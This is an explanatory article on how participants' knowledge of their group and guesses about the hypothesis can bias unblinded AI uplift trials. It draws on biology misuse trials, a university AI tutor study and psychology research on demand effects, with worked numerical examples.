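# Demand characteristics and hypothesis guessing in unblinded AI uplift trials

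## Why participants in AI uplift trials know which group they are in

An AI uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the system to some participants (the AI group) and withhold it from the rest (the control group, who usually have ordinary internet access). Participants almost always know which group they are in, and they can often guess what result the researchers expect. This may lead them to try harder, give up, or rely on the AI more than they otherwise would, and the measured effect of the AI then includes those reactions.

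Researchers do not agree on what to call these trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, use "human uplift study" but call the term a misnomer, since some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial) and lists conflicting uses of "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

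### What the groups receive and what researchers score

The research group Active Site ran the largest published trial in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 beginners worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The control group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The AI group could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Assessors scored physical results, such as the share of living cells in a sample.

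Other trials score work done on paper or on screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with a technical background did coding tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and researchers graded the plans against 14 weighted pass/fail indicators. The comparison group also had an AI, the existing model Kimi K3, because the developer wanted to know what its new model, Beam, would add. In some other trials, the control group could consult human experts.

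Developers and governments want these results because a benchmark, which scores a model's answers to fixed questions, doesn't measure what a user can do with the model. A model may be able to explain how to culture cells while a beginner fails to get the right instructions out of it, or gets them and still kills the cells. Beam's developer ran its trial to help judge the marginal risk of release, meaning the danger the model would add to what people can already obtain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading companies have committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and that they cite the results in public model reports to support claims about risk. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations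 publicly. None of these commitments or laws specifically requires an uplift trial, but where a trial does inform a release decision, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if the estimate is too low, or needlessly hold back a useful one if it is too high.

### Random assignment and blinding

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the AI, with a probability fixed beforehand. In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician ran the draw with a program that took its starting values from a public source of random numbers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else at the moment of assignment. It does not prevent differences from arising afterwards, once people know which group they are in.

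Blinding keeps people from knowing who is in which group. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting randomized trials, explains how each party's knowledge of the groups can distort a result. It also advises against the term "double blind". Researchers who surveyed authors about 200 trials reported as double blind found 18 different combinations of people who had actually been blinded. A report should therefore say which parties were blinded. Four parties matter here.

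| Party | What can go wrong if they know the groups | Did they know in the Active Site trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | They respond differently to a new treatment, seek other help, or drop out | Yes |
| Staff | They encourage one group more, or measure it more often | No, except two coordinators who collected samples |
| Assessors | They judge doubtful results more kindly in one group | No |
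| Analysts | They pick favorable outcomes or time points, or leave out awkward cases | No |

Hong and colleagues took several steps to blind the roles in the last three rows. Participants submitted samples under a code and used invented names, such as "Wise Wolf", in the laboratory. The coordinators mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them, and the analysts wrote their analysis code before learning which group each participant was in. Hong and colleagues state that blinding the participants themselves was infeasible.

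Drug trials usually hide group assignment with a placebo, a pill that matches the real one in color, size and taste. The equivalent in an AI uplift trial would be a sham AI, a non-working system that researchers present as a working one. But participants converse with the system throughout the task, and one who asks why her cells are dying and gets empty answers every day for eight weeks will notice. A sham would also be unsuitable for a control group that is supposed to represent people working without AI. Those participants must have no access to AI, and they learn which group they are in as soon as they try to open a chatbot and the page doesn't load. A trial like Beam's is different because both groups have a working model, so researchers could in principle hide which model is which.

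### What one control participant can infer

Besides knowing their group, participants in an uplift trial can use many cues to infer what the trial is testing and what the researchers expect of them. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term "demand characteristics" for such cues. *The Game Within the Game*, an article on experiments with violent video games, points out that they can appear anywhere a participant learns about the study, including its advertising, its instructions and the way the researchers introduce each task.

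Suppose a student named Nora joins a trial like Active Site's. The trial's procedures are the ones Hong and colleagues report, but Nora's thoughts are conjecture.

A prospective participant sees a notice at her university. The researchers are recruiting adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods, so she can tell that the trial concerns beginners. She will learn that it is about AI from the notice or soon afterward. To enroll, she must give informed consent and accept random assignment, so she can infer that there are at least two conditions. The researchers will pay her by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

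Nora then completes safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, which covers how to write a prompt, have a model read an image or a document, and guard against invented answers. Every participant takes this course before being randomly assigned to a group, because the two groups should start out equally familiar with AI. As a result, Nora now knows what the trial is about, and she has spent half a day learning to use a tool that she may not get.

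A participant is randomly assigned to the control group. She receives a Chromebook that blocks AI sites and hides the AI summaries above search results. The rules also bar her from using a chatbot for help outside the laboratory. The other group works in a separate room, so she cannot watch them, but she knows they have access to AI.

In the fifth session she answers twelve questionnaire items about how useful and easy to use she finds language models. She also answers questions about how much a language model would have helped her succeed, and do so sooner and in fewer attempts. It would be hard to ask someone who has no AI those questions without suggesting an answer. Each day she also rates her effort and frustration on that day's tasks. She answers the AI questions again in the eighth week, and in a survey at the end she reports whether she used an AI tool during the study.

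By then Nora has probably guessed that the researchers expect the AI group to do better. This is hypothesis guessing, and in this case she would be right. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only a benefit of AI, and chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If she had read that AI companies worry about bioweapons, she could just as reasonably have concluded that the researchers hope to show that beginners fail even with help. That guess would be wrong, but it would still be hypothesis guessing, and it could change her behavior as much as a right one.

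Some participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had already worked on evaluating language models. People with that experience are likely to recognize an uplift trial from fewer hints than other participants would need.

### Being studied, guessing the hypothesis, and knowing one's group

Suppose Nora skips her break to repeat a failed procedure. There are at least three possible explanations, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

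The Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by knowing that one is being studied. A participant may work harder, for example, because someone is watching. The effect can occur in either group, even among participants who have no idea what the study is about. Researchers cannot stop watching, because, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), laboratory participants need direct observation, both to collect data and to keep them safe. The paper calls for clear rules on how observers interact with participants. It also warns against pay that leaves participants feeling indebted, because that feeling could alter the results.

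Or Nora may work harder because of what she thinks the researchers expect. A change in behavior that comes from such a belief is a demand effect. Cues don't always produce this effect, since a participant can read them all correctly and behave as before. Orne was struck by how helpful research participants were. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts that they believed in science and tried to be what he called the "good subject". It is unclear how wanting to help would change Nora's behavior. If she thinks the researchers expect the control group to fail, she might try to help by taking her break instead of working harder.

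The remaining explanation is that Nora minds being in the control group. Control participants who work harder to match the treated group show compensatory rivalry, also called the John Henry effect. Those who reduce their effort or leave because they were denied the treatment show resentful demoralization. Nora could react in either way just from knowing that the treated group has something she does not, without any theory about the researchers.

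The AI group has its own reactions, including expectancy effects and over-reliance. An expectancy effect, or placebo effect, is a change in performance caused by a person's belief about what a treatment will do for them. For example, someone who trusts the AI to help them succeed may attempt steps they would otherwise have avoided. Over-reliance means using or trusting the AI more than is useful for the task, for instance by following its instructions when the cells are clearly dying. The word "expectancy" can cause confusion with demand effects, which come from what participants think the researchers expect of them rather than from what they expect of the AI.

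Whether any of this counts as error depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate. In the Active Site trial, the main estimand was the difference between the groups in the share of participants who completed three core tasks. That definition does not specify whether the estimate should include the effects of a difference in morale, and researchers disagree about whether participants' expectations distort the results or are part of real AI use.

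### What practitioners say about blinding

Little of this experience is published, because many uplift trials are confidential and published accounts often leave out the practical difficulties. Paskov and colleagues therefore interviewed people who run these trials. They contacted 53 experts and spoke to 16 in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials with an AI group and a control group. Six studies concerned biology, seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse, and the median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

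The team identified nine methodological challenges from the transcripts, including "expectancy effects", a phrase they use broadly for the general consequences of participants knowing that they have an AI. They write that blinding participants is often infeasible because interaction with the system is explicit, conversational and central to the task, so the results may reflect what users expect of AI as well as what the system can do. The experts mentioned partial remedies, such as blinding assessors or analysts, but the team does not think these solve the problem.

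The authors also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. Expectancy effects received the middle rating, which means that earlier kinds of trial faced the problem too, but the standard remedies are inadequate for language models. The authors do not explain this rating, but the likely reason is that the strongest standard remedy is a convincing placebo, and no placebo for a chatbot would fool participants through weeks of work. Trials can still blind the people who handle the results. An assessor who does not know Nora's group will score her sample fairly, but the sample already reflects the break she skipped or the afternoon she gave up on.

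The ratings are informed judgment rather than measurement. Two of the paper's authors made them, a third settled disagreements, and the paper describes the result as interpretive. The interview script had no question about blinding, and none of the 30 codes the team used to sort the transcripts refers to it. Expectancy effects is the only one of the nine challenges for which the paper quotes no expert, and the paper does not report how many of the 16 experts raised the subject. The interviews are decent evidence that people who run these trials see the problem and have no full solution, but they don't show the size or direction of the effect.

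Of the nine solutions that Paskov and colleagues describe, only post-hoc analysis is listed as addressing expectancy effects. It includes statistical work after the trial, such as adjusting for participants who broke the rules or dropped out, and close reading of the interaction logs, which are unusually detailed in uplift trials. Although the logs would show every search Nora made, they would show what she thought the researchers wanted only if someone had asked her.

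## How that knowledge can bias the measured effect of AI

If control participants like Nora skip their breaks to repeat failed procedures, the control group's results improve. The estimated uplift then shrinks, unless something improves the AI group's results by at least as much.

### Splitting the measured effect into its parts

A person's result on the task is Y(a, b), where a is 1 with access to the AI and 0 without it, and b is the person's reaction, such as extra effort, discouragement or over-reliance. Participants in the AI group have reaction b₁, and control participants have reaction b₀. The reaction a person would have outside any study is n.

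The researchers compare the average results of the two groups, so they measure Y(1, b₁) − Y(0, b₀). They want to know Y(1, n) − Y(0, n), the difference that AI would make outside the study. The two are related as follows:

Y(1, b₁) − Y(0, b₀) = [Y(1, n) − Y(0, n)] + [Y(1, b₁) − Y(1, n)] − [Y(0, b₀) − Y(0, n)]

In words, the measured effect equals the effect sought, plus whatever the AI group's reaction adds to its results, minus whatever the control group's reaction adds to its results. The equation holds for any numbers because Y(1, n) and Y(0, n) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

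Random assignment does not make the two groups' reactions equal, because the reactions begin after assignment. A larger trial reduces the random error in the measured effect but does not change the reactions. Researchers also cannot work out the size of the reactions from the results alone, because nobody in the trial reacts to being given AI without also having it.

### A worked example

Suppose that, outside any study, 50% of beginners would complete a task with AI and 40% without it. The true uplift is then 10 percentage points. The table shows what researchers would measure if one or both groups reacted to the trial.

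| Reaction | AI group | Control group | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Control participants are discouraged | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| Control participants are rivalrous | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| The AI group over-relies on the AI | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Discouraged controls and over-reliance | 45% | 34% | 11 points |
| Rivalrous controls and over-reliance | 45% | 46% | −1 point |

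The same AI appears four times as helpful when the control group is discouraged as when it tries to compete with the AI group. If the control group is discouraged and the AI group over-relies on the AI, the estimated effect is nearly right even though both groups' success rates are wrong, and no one could tell this from the results. If the control group competes and the AI group over-relies on the AI, the AI appears slightly harmful.

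These reactions are invented for the example, but psychologists have measured demand effects by telling participants the hypothesis. Unblinded medical and educational trials also offer some evidence on rivalry and demoralization.

### When equal reactions cancel

A reaction that adds the same number of percentage points to both groups' success rates does not bias the estimated effect of AI. If knowing that someone is watching raises the rates from 50% and 40% to 55% and 45%, the difference is still 10 percentage points. But both rates are now too high, which matters to anyone who wants to know how many beginners would succeed.

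The reactions cancel only if they change both groups' success rates by the same number of percentage points. If discouragement instead reduces each group's successes by a tenth, the rates fall from 50% and 40% to 45% and 36%, and the measured uplift is 9 points rather than 10.

Errors are larger when success rates are near 0% or 100%. Suppose the true rates are 95% with AI and 85% without, and extra effort would add 10 points to each group's rate if there were room. The control group reaches 95%, but the AI group cannot go above 100%, so the measured uplift is 5 points instead of 10. Now suppose the true rates are 12% and 2%, and frustration would lower each by 8 points if there were room. The AI group falls to 4% and the control group to zero, so the measured uplift is 4 points instead of 10. Success rates in misuse trials may well be near 0%, since these trials give difficult laboratory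 work to beginners.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists floors and ceilings as a problem in their own right. Its example is a group of experts who already do a task almost perfectly, so AI cannot improve their scores. A floor or ceiling also means that a reaction shared by both groups may still bias the measured effect.

### Errors that overstate or understate misuse risk

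Demoralized controls make a model look more dangerous than it is. So do participants in the AI group who try harder because they believe the study expects them to outperform the controls, which *Principles and Guidelines* gives as its example of hypothesis guessing. Rivalrous controls make a model look safer than it is, and over-reliance on the AI can do the same. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating its effect is probably the more serious mistake, because the developer may be unable to take the model back once people have copies of it.

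Over-reliance biases the result only if participants rely on the AI more than real users would. A malicious beginner might follow its instructions just as uncritically. If so, 45% is the true success rate with AI, and the trial has correctly found an uplift of 5 points.

Rivalry can also lead control participants to break the rules. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, particularly where the control group has internet access. A patient in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, but Nora can find a chatbot on her phone. If she uses one, the researchers count an AI-assisted result as a control result, which again makes the uplift look too small.

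Dropout is harder to assess because the direction of the error depends on who leaves and how the analysts count them. *Principles and Guidelines* describes a case in which the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, leaving a more skilled control group. It concludes that this inflates the apparent effect of AI, but a more skilled control group would shrink it. Suppose 50 of 100 participants with AI and 40 of 100 control participants would succeed, and ten of the control participants who would have failed leave. If the analysts exclude those ten, the control group's success rate rises to 40 out of 90, or 44%, and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to about 6. If the analysts count them as failures, the rate stays at 40% and the uplift at 10 points.

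Neither excluding the people who leave nor counting them as failures is right in every case. Suppose now that the ten who leave are typical participants, four of whom would have succeeded. Excluding them gives the correct rate of 40% (36 out of 90), while counting them as failures gives 36% and raises the measured uplift to 14 points.

### From a belief to a changed result

In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush separate three things that determine how a study's cues affect a participant: whether she is aware of the hypothesis, whether she is motivated to comply with it, and what strategy she uses.

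The framework classifies participants' awareness by whether they have the right hypothesis, the wrong one, or none. A participant has the right one if she expects what the researchers' hypothesis predicts, even if she has not thought about the researchers. Someone who simply believes that chatbots are helpful therefore counts as aware, so the framework covers some of what other writers call expectancy effects.

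A participant's motivation determines whether she tries to produce the result she thinks the researchers expect or works against it. A participant who wants to help but has guessed wrong may accidentally undermine the hypothesis, and one who wants to spoil the study may accidentally support the hypothesis if she thinks the researchers expect the opposite of what it predicts.

Psychologists often describe these motivations as roles. The good participant tries to confirm the hypothesis, and the negative participant tries to disprove it. The apprehensive participant worries about how the researchers will judge her. The faithful participant follows the instructions and does not act on her suspicions. The table applies these roles to participants who have correctly guessed that the researchers expect AI to help.

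| Role | In the AI group | In the control group | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Works harder | Holds back | Too high |
| Negative | Holds back | Works harder | Too low |
| Apprehensive | Works harder, but may avoid the AI | Works harder | Too high or too low |
| Faithful | No change | No change | Correct |

Corneille and Lush group apprehensive participants with those who work against the hypothesis. This doesn't fit an uplift trial well, because fear of looking incompetent gives people in both arms a reason to try harder. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that participants may underreport their AI use for fear of seeming dependent on it, and the same fear could lead them to use it less.

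#### What a participant in a misuse trial might want

In a trial of an AI tutor, a participant who wants to be helpful will presumably try to show that the tutor works. The helpful result is less obvious in a trial of whether AI lets beginners build a virus. A participant who is afraid of bioweapons might want a large uplift, so that the developer adds safeguards, or a small one, for reassurance. Someone who wants AI to remain freely available would hope for a small uplift. A participant who wants to please the researchers must first guess whether the researchers would rather find a danger or rule one out.

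A participant who wants the trial to show a large uplift has reason to do her best if she has the AI and to do badly if she doesn't. Participants probably want different results, so some of these effects may offset one another within each group. The effects of rivalry don't offset one another in this way, because rivalry pushes everyone who feels it in the same direction. Many participants may have no view about the result and care more about the pay or about learning laboratory skills.

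#### Whether effort can change a hard task

The third part of the framework is strategy, and Corneille and Lush describe three strategies. A participant can fake a response, for example by giving a high rating she doesn't believe. She can deliberately imagine an experience and so really have it, as people do when a film frightens them. Or she can produce the experience without realizing it, which they call phenomenological control. In one experiment they recount, participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None did, but about 30% of participants later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

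These strategies can change what Nora reports about her effort or frustration on a questionnaire, but they can't keep her cells alive. The framework deals with subjective experiences, and Corneille and Lush leave aside the many effects those experiences may have on behavior. They mention a 2012 study in which participants walked faster or slower depending on what the experimenter expected. But a beginner can't choose to succeed at culturing cells the way anyone can choose to change their walking speed.

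An objective score protects against participants who want to fake success, but not against those who want to fail or who stop trying, because failing on purpose is easy. Deliberate failure would exaggerate the uplift if it happened in the control group and hide the uplift if it happened in the AI group.

Honest effort can raise a score if the task rewards persistence. Suppose a control participant has a 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Her chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.097)⁵, or 40%. With four attempts it is 34%, and with six it is 46%. In the worked example, the discouraged controls succeed 34% of the time and the rivalrous controls 46%, so one attempt fewer or more per person would be enough to produce those errors.

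Extra attempts matter much less if the participant lacks essential knowledge. If her chance is 0.5% per attempt, a sixth attempt raises her overall chance from about 2.5% to 3%. Real attempts are also not independent, since someone who has misunderstood a step is likely to repeat the mistake. Effort is therefore most likely to bias a trial when participants can try repeatedly and success is difficult but within their reach.

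### Whether expectations are part of the effect

People who use AI outside a study also know that they have it and have expectations about it. According to Paskov and colleagues, the central choice in interpreting an unblinded trial is whether to treat behavior that comes from those expectations as part of realistic AI use or as a confound, meaning something that distorts the estimate.

Those who regard expectations as a confound want the trial to isolate what the model can do. Their ideal comparison would give both groups the same expectations, e, and estimate Y(1, e) − Y(0, e). This is the usual view in psychology. Corneille and Lush quote a 2013 article in which Walter Boot and colleagues complained that almost no psychological interventions match expectations between groups. Boot and colleagues called this "a fundamental design flaw that potentially undermines any causal inference".

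There are also practical reasons to exclude the effect of participants' expectations from the estimate. If beginners do better simply because they believe they have expert help, they might get the same confidence from any chatbot, including one that is already public, so holding back a new model would not prevent the gain. Expectations also change as people become familiar with AI, and they may depend on how the researchers describe the system. An estimate that includes them is therefore harder to compare with one from another trial or to apply a year later.

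However, people who use a released model know what it is, and if their confidence in it helps them persist, that is a consequence of the release. The relevant estimand is then Y(1, n₁) − Y(0, n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the reactions people ordinarily have with and without AI. Removing the difference between n₁ and n₀ would give the effect in a world where people use AI without believing that it helps them.

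The most worrying effect of confidence may be that it leads someone to try to build a weapon when they would never have tried without AI. An uplift trial cannot detect this, because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the task. It can only measure how confidence affects people's work once they have started.

The two sides are answering different questions, one about the model's capability and the other about access to the model. If 3 of the 10 points of uplift come from confidence, the model's capability adds 7 points and access to it adds 10. Corneille and Lush make a similar point about the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own while an experimenter strokes it in time with their hidden real hand. Expectations are a serious problem for a researcher who claims to have found how the brain combines sight and touch, but not for one who claims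 only that the procedure changes what people report. Likewise, saying that giving beginners a model raised their success rate by 10 points is a weaker claim than saying that the model's knowledge did so.

Neither side has a reason to include control participants' resentment at losing a draw, since there is no draw outside the trial. But researchers must decide whose ordinary behavior n describes. Paskov and colleagues point out that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives and incentives from real attackers. A determined attacker without AI might work as hard as a control participant trying to outdo the AI group, so 46% could be a better estimate of his chances than 40%. With AI, he would presumably also work harder than the average participant, so it would be a mistake to correct only the control group's rate.

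### Lower engagement in the Maryland tutor trial

If the AI group spends less time on a task than the control group, its members may have lost interest in the study, which would be an artifact. Or the AI may have done some of their work, in which case people who use it outside the study would spend less time too.

A trial at the University of Maryland may be an example. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025. They randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructors had selected.

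Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. It also reduced the number of days students were active on the course website by 0.51 standard deviations, and their recorded participation there, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90. Across all courses, final grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical evidence.

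Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor replaced some of students' existing learning activities. Some replacement is expected, since a student can ask the tutor about a deadline instead of looking it up. But they are concerned that the fall in participation extends beyond looking up information. In the classes with the tutor, students who used it were more likely than those who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

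If this explanation is right, the lower engagement is part of the effect of access. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. The decision was about access, so the relevant question was what students would do once they had it, including whether they would study less. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

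Researchers could remove this effect by mistake if they adjust for time spent. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI access may increase motivation and so distort estimates of productivity, and it recommends reporting results both with and without this adjustment. The adjusted result would be misleading if the AI itself had changed how long people worked. In the Maryland trial, adjusting for time would mean comparing students who studied less because they had a tutor with control students who studied less for other reasons.

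Low usage is a serious problem for the replacement explanation, however. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and that about 40% of those used it for a single session. If the tutor could affect grades only through use, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all students would mean a drop of nearly 2 standard deviations among those who used it, which is not believable for a tool that many of them opened once. Bartanen concludes that if the effects are real, being assigned to the AI group must have affected students in some way other than through using the tutor.

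The instructors may have changed how they taught. They knew they were in the AI group, and the researchers sent them suggested talking points and a weekly email with usage statistics. An instructor who expected students to rely on the tutor might have assigned fewer online activities. That would be the instructor's reaction to the trial rather than a result of students using AI, although it might also happen in an ordinary rollout. With only 30 instructors, the two groups of instructors could also have differed by chance. Lower engagement could therefore be a real effect of AI access, but the trial is weak evidence that the tutor caused it by replacing students' work.

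Engagement doesn't always fall when students get AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or one term later. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Engagement changed by −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.20, so it may have fallen moderately, but probably not as much as in Maryland. The comparison is rough because some classes measured engagement by attendance and others by homework or time online.

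These instructors were not blinded either, and they had reason to want their own tools to succeed. A researcher isolating the AI's capability would treat their enthusiasm as a confound. But Li and colleagues studied what happens when instructors take charge of AI in their classrooms, and they describe the instructors' sense of ownership as part of the approach they tested.

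## Experiments that tell participants the hypothesis

Researchers can measure how much participants' beliefs about the hypothesis change their behavior by telling a randomly chosen group what the study is supposed to find. They keep everything else the same and compare that group with the remaining participants.

Results vary widely. On average, telling participants the hypothesis shifts their responses slightly toward it, but in several large recent experiments it did not shift them at all.

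### Orne's demonstrations

Martin Orne came to the subject while studying whether hypnotized people obey an experimenter more than people who are awake. He needed a task that awake people would refuse, but he failed to find one, as he recounts in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962).

Participants received a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add each pair of neighboring numbers, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, while the participants were still working. In a second version, participants picked up a card after finishing each sheet. Every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still worked for several hours, and said afterward that they thought the task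 was an endurance test or something similar.

Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had only three or four people. It also shows obedience rather than a demand effect, since the participants did what the experimenter told them and had nothing to guess. But it suggests that people will put up with more tedium in a study than elsewhere. Acquaintances who were asked by Orne's team to do five push-ups as a favor typically asked "Why?", while people who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?"

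Orne's evidence for demand effects came from other studies. In a 1959 study of hypnosis, he found a particular effect only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Orne himself pointed out that these participants may have worked out the hypothesis by noticing how they behaved, which weakens the evidence. An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling the cues participants receive, as Orne and Karl Scheibe did in a study published in 1964.

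Other researchers had reported that sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from normal sights and sounds, had striking psychological effects. Orne suspected that the careful health screening, alarming release forms and panic button caused some of these effects. He and Scheibe gave one group the forms and the button but no deprivation. Each participant spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and some optional arithmetic. A control group of ten spent the four hours in the same way, but had no panic button and knew they were control subjects.

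Participants took a set of tests before and after the four hours, which gave 14 measures. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of them. Six of the differences were statistically significant at the 10% level, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

When Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) repeated the experiment in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, closely following the original procedures with ten people in each group, they found no significant difference on any measure. Neither study is conclusive, because groups of ten give only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. But Barabasz and colleagues also point out that attitudes had changed. By 1991 many people regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial, and the study's participants thought well of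 it. A panic button may frighten only people already inclined to believe the room is dangerous. If so, the same cue in an uplift trial could affect daily chatbot users differently from people who distrust chatbots.

Orne and Scheibe's control participants knew that they were controls, as control participants do in every uplift trial. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of alarming cues on one group with any effect of the label "control" on the other. Orne wrote that participants who see themselves as controls may be in a materially different situation.

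### Expectations passed on by experimenters

While Orne studied what participants infer, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied what experimenters convey without meaning to. In one of his designs, student experimenters showed participants photographs of faces and asked them to rate how successful the person in each photograph had been. Rosenthal led some experimenters to expect high ratings and others to expect low ratings. The ratings tended to match what the experimenter expected, even though all the experimenters read out the same instructions.

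Rosenthal found something similar with rats. Students who believed their rats had been bred to run mazes well recorded better performances than students who believed theirs were dull, although he had assigned ordinary rats at random. Rats can't guess a hypothesis, so the students must have handled them differently or recorded their runs inaccurately.

Other psychologists disputed these results, and in 1969 a group led by Theodore Barber reported five failed attempts to replicate the effect in people. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin later reviewed 345 studies and concluded that such expectations do influence behavior. The 2012 walking-speed experiment is a more recent example of this influence.

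Giving experimenters a stronger incentive to produce this kind of bias does not always increase it. According to Orne, Rosenthal found the most bias when experimenters were personally invested in the outcome, and much less when he paid them for "good results". Orne thought the payment made them so aware of their own wishes that they took care not to act on them.

Staff can favor one group in this way only if they know who is in it. Most of the staff in the Active Site trial did not know, so they could have made all the participants more hopeful or discouraged, but could not have encouraged the AI group in particular. In the Maryland tutor trial, every instructor knew whether their own students had the tutor.

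### The average effect and its spread

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. Because results from the same study tend to resemble one another, the team used a three-level statistical model, which separates variation within studies from variation between them.

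The studies measured different things on different scales, so the team converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g. For an experiment that compares people who learned the hypothesis with people who did not, it is

g = J × (average of those told − average of those not told) / standard deviation

where a positive number means a shift toward the hypothesis. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a tendency to overstate differences in small samples. With 40 participants, it reduces the result by about 2%.

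The average shift was g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). If responses follow a bell curve, this means the average person who learned the hypothesis responded more in line with it than 58% of those who did not.

That confidence interval describes only how precisely the team estimated the average effect. To show how much the effect varies between experiments, they also calculated a prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in 95% of new experiments of the same kind. It runs from −0.46 to 0.89. True effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, or √(0.28² + 0.18²) = 0.33 combined. Uncertainty about the average raises this to 0.34, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of the average of 0.21.

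If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero and about a fifth are above 0.5. An effect below zero means that learning the hypothesis moved people away from it.

For a researcher planning a single trial, this spread matters more than the average. Another hundred studies would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval almost as wide, because the spread comes from real differences between experiments. Subtracting 0.21 from a trial's result to correct for demand would therefore be a mistake. If demand had in fact lowered the result by 0.3, the "corrected" figure would be 0.51 too low. Coles and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics can create false effects, hide real ones, and bias estimates in either direction, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

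In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner had a confederate (someone secretly working with the researchers) tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before the study began. The participants then did a laboratory task in which their responses could support or contradict the hypothesis. They tended to support it, but how much depended on their attitudes toward the experiment or the experimenter, and on other individual differences.

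In an uplift trial, control participants may like the researchers less once they learn that they won't get the AI. If so, they would become less willing to help confirm the hypothesis, and a demand effect that began equally strong in both groups would end up stronger in the AI group.

### Large experiments that found no effect

Many researchers worry that paid online survey respondents will give the answers the researchers seem to want. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people.

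In one experiment, respondents read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, respondents chose between news items from outlets that favored their own party, the other party or neither. The other experiments were about a job applicant's race, welfare recipients described as lazy or unlucky, and the use of force against a country developing nuclear weapons.

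Mummolo and Peterson also decided at random how much each respondent would learn about the purpose of the experiment. Depending on the survey, people received no information, a hint or an explicit statement of the hypothesis. In one survey, some people read that the researchers expected a positive effect and others that they expected a negative one. The outcome was a difference between two differences:

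(treatment − control, among those told) − (treatment − control, among those not told)

This calculation ignores any shift that is the same in the treatment and control conditions, so it would suit uplift trials too.

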